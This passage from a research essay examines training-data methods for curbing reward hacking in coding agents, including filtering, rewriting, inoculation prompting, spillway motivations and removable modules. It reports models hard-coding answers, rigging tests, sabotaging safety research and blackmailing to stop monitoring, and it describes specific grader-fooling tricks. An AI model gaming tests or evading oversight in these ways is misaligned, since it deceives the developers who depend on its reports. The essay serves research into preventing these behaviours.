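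Attackers also had time to exploit the flaws, because more than a third of PHP websites ran versions that the official releases did not cover. The PHP team published source code for patching some of those versions, but many owners will never apply it. In November, PHP released another update, which Cybernews' *PHP releases emergency patches for critical remote code execution flaws* says fixed 18 numbered vulnerabilities. According to Fakti.bg's *Critical vulnerabilities put websites worldwide at risk*, OpenAI warned that AI's ability to find flaws before attackers do can also speed up exploit development.

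A developer who wants to limit misuse could reasonably conclude that a widely available model should know less about exploits, but that is a different goal from making an agent honest about its own tests. If one developer removed exploit techniques to reduce gaming, its customers would lose help with audits like Calif's, while attackers could switch to another model. The PHP audit required knowledge of memory management and of how web servers handle requests, not admiration for hackers. A filter aimed at text that celebrates hacking should keep all of that knowledge.

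### What an agent ignorant of cheats would get wrong

Losing too much of this knowledge could even increase gaming. Suppose a developer asks an agent to build graders for the next round of reinforcement learning. If the agent has never read about submissions that overwrite a grader's answer files, it may store the answers where submitted code can access them. The next model would then train against a grader that rewards cheating, and might learn to cheat even if the developer chose its pretraining text carefully.

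A reviewing agent would have similar trouble. Suppose another agent adds a small file that changes failed tests to passes just before the summary appears. A reviewer that doesn't know test tools load such files would see a tidy change and a full set of passes.

The evidence is mixed on whether a model needs to know about bad behaviour to avoid it. Lee and colleagues varied how often the hazardous answers in their training examples were correct. Across 24 runs, models that retained more hazardous knowledge tended to be better at refusing hazardous questions while answering harmless ones, with a moderate correlation of 0.54. But Rathi and Radford found that models trained on data with medical text filtered out learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did.

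The two results may be compatible. A model can refuse a whole subject just by recognising it, which may even be easier if the subject looks unfamiliar. But to refuse only some requests within a subject, it needs to understand how they differ from the acceptable ones. Gaming is closer to the second case, because an agent should attack a grader when the grader's owner asks it to, but not when the agent's own score is at stake.

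### What a narrow filter would cost

A filter that removed only admiration would avoid most of these problems, but no real filter is that precise. The two-pass filter in the earlier worked example removed 995 innocent pages from a corpus of a million, or about 0.1%. The errors would not be spread evenly. If the corpus had 10,000 innocent pages on security, testing and debugging, and all the errors fell among them, the filter would remove about a tenth of the text that teaches these skills. The first pass alone removed 19,900 innocent pages, nearly twice as many as the corpus would have on these subjects.

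Filtering out a tenth of the pages would remove less than a tenth of the skill, because the web explains most techniques many times. An agent can learn how Python loads test files from the official manual as well as from a student's boast. Knowledge tends to survive partial filtering. Anthropic's filter for weapons text removed only a third of the model's advantage over guessing, but O'Brien and colleagues reached chance level with a filter that deliberately removed too much. Surviving knowledge is a failure for a biosecurity filter, but here it would include skills that the developer wants to keep. The agent would mainly lose tricks that only one or two of the removed posts described, and those may matter for spotting unusual cheats.

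A developer can also restore lost knowledge with later training. *RedSage* continues pretraining an existing general model on security text, mixed with general text so that the model doesn't lose other knowledge. *MiST* (2026) also adds security training in midtraining, after removing vulnerability records that appear in two of its tests. A developer worried about gaming could add manuals, bug reports and defensive write-ups at this stage, and leave out text that boasts about cheating.

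It is uncertain how much text a model would need to relearn these skills. Glarou and Jaggi's largest filtered model matched the unfiltered model at predicting medical papers after training on 100,000 tokens of them, but O'Brien and colleagues' models still lagged behind on biology questions after 305 million tokens. Predicting the next word of a medical paper may be easier to relearn than the facts in it. A developer would at least have plenty of material, since *RedSage* identified about 89.8 billion tokens of possible security text on the web, almost 300 times as much as O'Brien and colleagues used to retrain their models.

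Supplying facts in the prompt is even easier, and should work when the agent knows what to look up, such as how a test tool loads its settings. But the questions in *Deep Ignorance* came with the one abstract that contained the answer, whereas an agent tracing a false pass has to choose where to look among thousands of lines of code. If it has never learned that a check can pass for the wrong reason, it won't know to look up the rule about brackets in Python, and it will report that the total is correct.

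## Ways to keep the text and change what the model learns from it

To keep those skills, a developer can leave text about exploits in the training data and try to change what the model learns from it. The developer can rewrite or label the text, tell the model during reinforcement learning that cheating is allowed, or store the knowledge in a removable part of the model. Most tests of these methods have measured harmful advice or general misconduct, so there is little direct evidence about task gaming.

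### Rewriting the pages

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) had a small language model rewrite harmful web pages instead of deleting them. Two classifiers scored each page for harm from 0 to 5, and the team used the higher score to miss as little harmful text as possible. Pages scoring 1 to 3 became lessons, podcasts or conversations that kept the facts and explained why the subject was sensitive. Pages scoring 4 or 5 became dialogues in which an assistant declines a harmful request and explains why. The model then turned those dialogues into articles like those on an educational website. One source page showed a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the new version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains what lynching was.

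The team pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different mixtures, then gave them instruction training that included examples of refusals. After that, all the models refused nearly every harmful request. The team then trained them further on school mathematics, which tends to weaken the habit of refusing, and tested them again.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests answered after the mathematics training |
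|---|---|
| All web text, unchanged | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| Refusal dialogues added as well | 25.1% |
| Moral education articles added as well | 20.0% |
| Warning tags added as well | About 8% |

Training on only the safest pages made the model comply with harmful requests more often than training on everything. Maini and colleagues think that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. The safest pages may also cover a narrower range of subjects, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of never seeing unsafe text. By the team's own figures, moral education lowered compliance by 5.1 points, the smallest of the three drops from added text, although the team credits it with the largest gain. The team also mentions a modest increase in refusals of harmless requests, but a test on 300 such requests found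 no increase.

A developer could treat pages that celebrate cheating in the same way. Take the student's blog post about a grader that checked only the output file's date. A rewritten version might read:

> The grader checked only the output file's date, so running `touch` on an old file earned full marks. The lecturer used those marks to decide which topics to teach again, and skipped the one that half the class hadn't understood. Comparing the file's contents with a stored answer would have caught the cheating.

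This keeps the technique, adds the repair, and replaces the boast with an account of who was misled.

Flagging an innocent page by mistake does less harm in rewriting than in filtering. In the earlier worked example, deleting everything the first pass flagged would lose 19,900 innocent pages. Rewriting those pages would keep most of what they teach if the rewriting model got the details right, but that is far from certain. The excerpt of the Duluth conversation in the paper no longer mentions the town or the year, and a page about test tools would lose most of its value if a small model dropped a file name or an option. Rewriting also leaves the cheat on the page, so a model could still learn the act but not the disapproval, as in the experiments on negated claims.

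### Marking text as good or bad

An older method adds labels to the text but leaves every sentence unchanged. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) automatically scored each sentence or line of code. They put one marker before text that scored above a threshold and another before the rest, and the model learned to predict each kind of text after its marker. When they later used the model, they always started it with the marker for high-scoring text.

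These models had only 124 million parameters. One experiment estimated how toxic each sentence was, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 with the markers. Filtering also worked well, but in two of the three experiments it damaged general ability more than any other method. Markers worked better when they were present from the start of training. In an experiment on leaks of personal information, models trained with markers throughout scored 0.0013, while models trained with them only in the second half scored 0.0018.

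The results on code, which matter most for agents, were weaker. The labels separated lines that followed Python's style guide from lines that broke it. Filtering reduced violations more than the markers did. On programming problems, the models trained with markers did worse than ordinary models and no better than those trained with filtering.

Maini and colleagues inserted a single warning tag at a random 5% or so of positions in harmful passages, and never in safe ones. They also used the tag to steer the finished model. At each step, their search procedure takes several possible continuations, calculates how likely the model is to produce the tag after each one, and discards the half with the highest probabilities. When the team introduced the tag only after pretraining, the model still answered about 30% of harmful requests, nearly four times as many as when it had seen the tag from the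 start.

If a classifier wrongly marks a page about debugging as text about cheating, the model can still learn what the page explains as long as the page is labelled rather than filtered out, which is a clear advantage of labels. But labels can steer the model away from cheating only if it can recognise a cheat as it writes one. Cheats in code often look innocent because the same code can be acceptable elsewhere, as with a table of fixed answers, which is a cheat in a repaired function but proper in a demonstration.

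Reinforcement learning is a bigger worry. If an agent always starts from the good marker and a faulty grader rewards it for rigging tests, training will link the rigging to the good marker, and the distinction learned in pretraining may have little effect by the end. Neither team tested labels under training that rewards the unwanted behaviour.

### Permitting the cheat during training

Inoculation is meant to limit the consequences of cheating, on the assumption that the grader will reward some of it whatever the model has read. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to misbehave elsewhere. As Jose and Stastny recount, the models pretended to share their developers' aims, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals.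 The most reliable remedy was to say in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable. The models still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misconduct did not follow.

A month earlier, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea in *Inoculation Prompting*, using supervised training on worked examples. Each set of examples taught a useful skill together with a bad habit. In one set, the programs solved coding problems by hard-coding the test answers. In another, the user's guess at each mathematics problem was always correct, so a model could learn to agree with users instead of calculating. The researchers asked for the bad habit in every training prompt, for example by telling the model to hard-code the answers, and left that instruction out when they tested the model. The model learned most of the skill and much less of the habit.

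The proposed explanation is that a model that already cheats on request has little left to learn from examples of cheating. Prompts that made the model cheat more often before training generally gave better protection, though the relationship was noisy.

The same reasoning applies to GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method in which the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same reward. Suppose honest attempts at a task always fail, and a prompt makes the model cheat successfully 99% of the time. If attempts are independent, all eight attempts will cheat successfully in 92% of groups (0.99 to the eighth power), and those groups won't change the model. Without the prompt, GRPO strongly reinforces a rare successful cheat. The drawback of using the prompt is that the model doesn't learn anything useful from those tasks either.

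Inoculation has other limits. The developer has to know in advance which bad behaviour to permit. Wichers and colleagues found that the prompts sometimes made models more willing to follow harmful requests, and that longer training sometimes weakened the protection. The method also prevents the wider misconduct better than it prevents gaming. The forum post *Maybe we should pretrain on synthetic data about good-but-reward-hacking AIs* points out that Anthropic's inoculated models still cheated when tested and became somewhat misaligned, and that *Steering RL Training* also found cheating after inoculation. Jose and Stastny reproduced the protection against wider misconduct, but Golechha, Black and Bloom measured no such benefit in different models.

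### Giving the urge to cheat an outlet

In *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, the safety research organisation Redwood Research proposed training a model to have a harmless wish for a high score alongside its wish to help. If the model then learns to cheat in reinforcement learning, the wish for a high score accounts for the cheating, much as a spillway carries excess water safely past a dam. During use, the developer tells the model that its score is already at the maximum, which should leave only the wish to help. Redwood Research isn't sure that any wish to help would survive the training.

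The first experiment, *Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"*, used Llama 3.3 70B and had three stages:

- **Documents.** The model read 5.2 million tokens about PRISM-4, an invented AI with a mild wish for a score of 1, mixed with 14.4 million tokens of ordinary web text. A small extra set of documents described two ways to cheat.
- **Worked examples.** In 200 coding problems, PRISM-4 noted that its wish for a score was unsatisfied and decided to hard-code the answers.
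- **Reinforcement learning.** The model practised on 93 coding problems. Each had one wrong test, so an honest program could never earn the reward. The prompt told the model that its wish was unsatisfied.

The researchers then tested it on ten other problems, with a prompt that said the model's wish was satisfied. They compared it with models that had received only an inoculation prompt during reinforcement learning.

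| Method | Cheating when tested |
|---|---|
| Spillway, all three stages | About 10% |
| Spillway without the worked examples | About 100% |
| Best prompt that permitted cheating in general | About 50% |
| Prompt that told the model to hard-code the answers | About 0% |

The researchers acknowledge that the comparison with the general prompt is unfair, because the prompted models had no preparation before reinforcement learning. The specific prompt did best, but a developer who knows exactly how agents will cheat could instead detect and penalise that cheating. The spillway method relied on the same knowledge, because its worked examples showed the cheat that reinforcement learning later rewarded.

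It is also doubtful that the model acquired anything like a wish for a score. Before reinforcement learning, it already cheated about 40% of the time when told that its wish was unsatisfied and almost never when told that it was satisfied. The model may simply have learned to cheat after one phrase and not after another. Its cheating on simple problems with correct tests supports this explanation, since an honest answer would have satisfied the wish just as well. Since every training problem was faulty, the model gained no useful skill. The researchers note that not training the model at all would have been the best policy in this setting.

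### Documents about good AIs that cheat

Inoculation prompts and the spillway method both require the developer to control what the model is told during reinforcement learning. The *Maybe we should pretrain* post suggests using documents from an earlier training stage instead. It builds on Marks and colleagues' account, in which each training example is evidence about the assistant's character. When training rewards the assistant for cheating, the model must infer what kind of AI would do that.

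Bayes' rule shows how the documents might help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after instruction training the model could act as any of three characters. The honest one rigs a test in 0.1% of attempts, and the other two each do so in 50%. The table shows the weight on each character before and after the model cheats once.

| Character | Before a cheat | After a cheat | Before a cheat, with documents | After a cheat, with documents |
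|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good and honest | 90% | 1.8% | 82% | 0.9% |
| Good, but cheats in training | 1% | 9.8% | 9% | 49.5% |
| Bad | 9% | 88.4% | 9% | 49.5% |

When a model has read little about good AIs that cheat, a single example of cheating makes the bad character by far the most likely. Adding documents that make such AIs more familiar lowers the bad character's probability after that example to about 50%. An inoculation prompt instead tells the model to cheat. If even a good and honest AI would cheat when told to, cheating is no evidence of bad character, and the probabilities of the characters don't change.

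The main risk is that the documents also make cheating more likely. In the example, they raise the chance of cheating on the first attempt from 5.1% to 9.1%, because characters that cheat now have more weight. The post's author accepts that the documents could make an agent cheat earlier and more often, and that the habit might carry over into ordinary use. One commenter suggested that AIs trained to resist cheating, and to report it in others, might be safer. The author replied that developers should still train for that, and that the documents would be a fallback in case that training failed.

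Jose and Stastny ran the closest test of this idea, using their documents that present reward hacking as acceptable. They mixed about 200 million tokens of these documents with an equal amount of ordinary text. During reinforcement learning, the prompt included hints that the model could pass the faulty tests by ending the program before the checks ran or by hard-coding the answers.

Afterwards, the team averaged ten measures of misconduct. Eight came from conversations between the model and an AI auditor, and two came from staged situations in which the model could blackmail someone to stop a new monitoring system or frame a colleague for a trading violation.

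The documents made models cheat sooner and left them more misaligned. Every run with the documents scored worse than every run without them, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. On average, the models trained on the documents also did worse on each of the ten measures.

Models trained on the documents already misbehaved in the monitoring scenario before reinforcement learning, and diluting the documents with more ordinary text did not reduce the misbehavior. But leaving that scenario out of the average did not change the overall result.

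Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the link they were meant to break, between reward hacking and bad character. In the example above, the documents would add weight to the bad character as well as to the one they describe. They also had to counteract a far larger body of pretraining text, unlike the team's other documents, which linked reward hacking to a style of ethical reasoning.

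A permissive prompt during reinforcement learning still protected models that had read the documents, although one wording was unreliable. The experiment used one model and one set of tasks, and trained only a small set of added weights, so a larger effort might do better. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which Anthropic uses in training, discusses inoculation prompting.

### Confining misconduct to a named mode

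O'Brien and colleagues made a narrower claim in their documents about a special research mode, which don't describe bad behaviour as acceptable in general. They named the mode with a new token, a unit of text that the model had never seen, so that the model would learn what to associate with it only from the documents. A developer can also block the model from producing this token, so that it can't put itself into the mode.

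In one document, a user reports jaw pain and a heavy left arm after lifting weights. The AI, in the special mode, recommends ibuprofen and rest. A researcher then explains in a note that the symptoms could be signs of a heart attack, and that outside the mode the AI would have told the user to seek urgent care.

The team mixed 300 million tokens of these documents with an equal amount of ordinary text. In some versions of the later training on risky advice, the advice also had a harmless feature, such as being written in German.

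Outside the mode, the 120-billion-parameter model gave risky advice 21% of the time, versus 49% for a model that had the same prompts but not the documents. On the broader tests, the rates were the 17% and 41% given earlier. The use of German carried over outside the mode more than the risky advice did, so the model had partly separated the harmless habit from the harmful one. Ordinary inoculation prompting reduced risky advice more and did about as well on the broader tests.

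The boundary was weak, however. The researchers tested the model with prompts that did not contain the new token but named a similar mode.

| Prompt at test time | Risky advice | Broader misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | 21% | 17% |
| Assistant in sandbox mode | 38% | 27% |
| Assistant in simulation mode | 43% | 33% |
| Assistant in quarantine mode | 51% | 37% |

The word "quarantine" undid nearly all of the protection. "Sandbox" is more worrying in practice because coding agents commonly run in sandboxes (closed environments where they can't damage other systems), and their instructions may mention the sandbox.

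The method was also hard to tune. It worked inconsistently in the 30-billion-parameter version of the model, and in the 550-billion-parameter version it reduced broader misconduct but not risky advice. In a separate series of 120-billion-parameter models, broader misconduct was lowest, at 19%, with 300 million tokens of documents and rose to 26% with 1.8 billion. The researchers suggest that the examples of bad behaviour may have begun to outweigh the statement that they belonged to a special mode.

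Documents about harmless modes, including one where the AI relates every question to baking, cut broader misconduct by about 13 percentage points on average, compared with about 20 for documents about unsafe behaviour. Much of the effect may therefore come simply from learning that some behaviour belongs to a special mode, rather than from what the documents say about misconduct.

When reinforcement learning rewarded dangerous advice, training on documents covering several kinds of misconduct kept the model well behaved outside the mode in every run, while inoculation prompting failed in at least one. But when the training also rewarded following precise formatting instructions, inoculation prompting did better. Adding such instructions to the test questions brought back some of the misconduct in the models trained on documents.

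The documents described AIs that reward hack in the special mode, but the later training taught the model to give risky advice, so nobody has tested whether the method can confine gaming to that mode. A developer would also have to put the agent in the mode during training, and the agent's new coding skills would have to carry over outside the mode. The ability to follow formatting instructions did carry over, which is encouraging.

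### Knowledge in removable modules

All these methods leave knowledge of exploits spread throughout the model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, July 2026), by researchers at AE Studio and Anthropic, describes a way to store such knowledge separately. The researchers added small modules to every layer of a language model, one for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on a virology paper, the shared part of the model and the virology module predict the text together. The module always learns from the paper, but the shared part learns from it only some of the time. Specialised knowledge therefore builds up in the module, which a developer can later delete.

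Training on general text always updates the shared part. It sometimes also switches on a random module, so that general performance doesn't depend on which modules are present.

The team scored each model by comparing its predictions with those of an ordinary model at different points in its training. A score of 1 means the model predicts a kind of text as well as the fully trained ordinary model, and 0.6 means it does so as well as the ordinary model did after 60% of its training. The first experiment used a small model and children's stories, with four story topics standing in for sensitive subjects.

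| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after an attempt to restore them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models trained on filtered text | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| One model with modules | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Unlearning after ordinary training | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Scores for the removed topics are still high because predicting a children's story mostly requires knowing ordinary English. Deleting a module worked about as well as never training on the topic. Unlearning, which tries to suppress knowledge in a model that has already been trained, looked almost as good until the researchers briefly trained the model on the missing stories.

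A more realistic experiment did include cybersecurity. An 800-million-parameter model was trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects, which were virology, nuclear physics, cybersecurity, and the programming language Lisp, a stand-in for specialised code. Again, deleting modules removed the subjects about as well as filtering did, with little effect on the model's performance on general text. Further training on about half a million tokens from each removed subject did not restore much more of that subject than the same training did in filtered models. Because developers can switch each of the four modules on or off, one training run gives 16 versions of the model.

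The team also trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Larger models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on the subjects that the team removed. But Roland and colleagues caution that the larger models were still better at those subjects than the smaller ones.

The security text consisted of academic papers on security, cryptography, networks and operating systems. It did not include exploit code or contest write-ups, and the experiment measured how well models predicted text, not whether they could find a flaw or write a test. The researchers also don't know how instruction training or reinforcement learning would affect the separation. Anthropic has not used the method in any Claude model, and warns in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that some knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate it. This is probably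 true of exploits and ordinary programming, so deleting a security module might remove debugging skills along with exploit skills, or leave much of the exploit skill in the shared part of the model.

Text that admires cheating is hard to label, so another result is more useful for it. The researchers removed the labels from half of the training data of a 400-million-parameter model. A filter has to treat unlabelled pages as general text, so the filtered model learned a good deal about the sensitive subjects and scored 0.85 on them. The modular model trained on unlabelled pages with every module switched on, and it scored only 0.60 after the researchers deleted the modules. On general text it scored 0.96, slightly below the filtered model's 0.99. The team thinks that once a module has begun to specialise, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from similar unlabelled pages.

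But those missing labels were random, while a classifier for admiration would make systematic mistakes, such as overlooking understated admiration. Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open question.

A developer could train one module on pages that celebrate cheating and keep manuals, bug reports and defensive write-ups in the training data for the shared part. It is unclear whether a module can hold an attitude as well as it holds knowledge of virology. A single pretraining run would be enough to test this, because it would produce versions of the model with and without what it had learned mainly from the pages that celebrate cheating. Researchers could put both versions through the same reinforcement learning, with some faulty graders, and count how often each one cheats.
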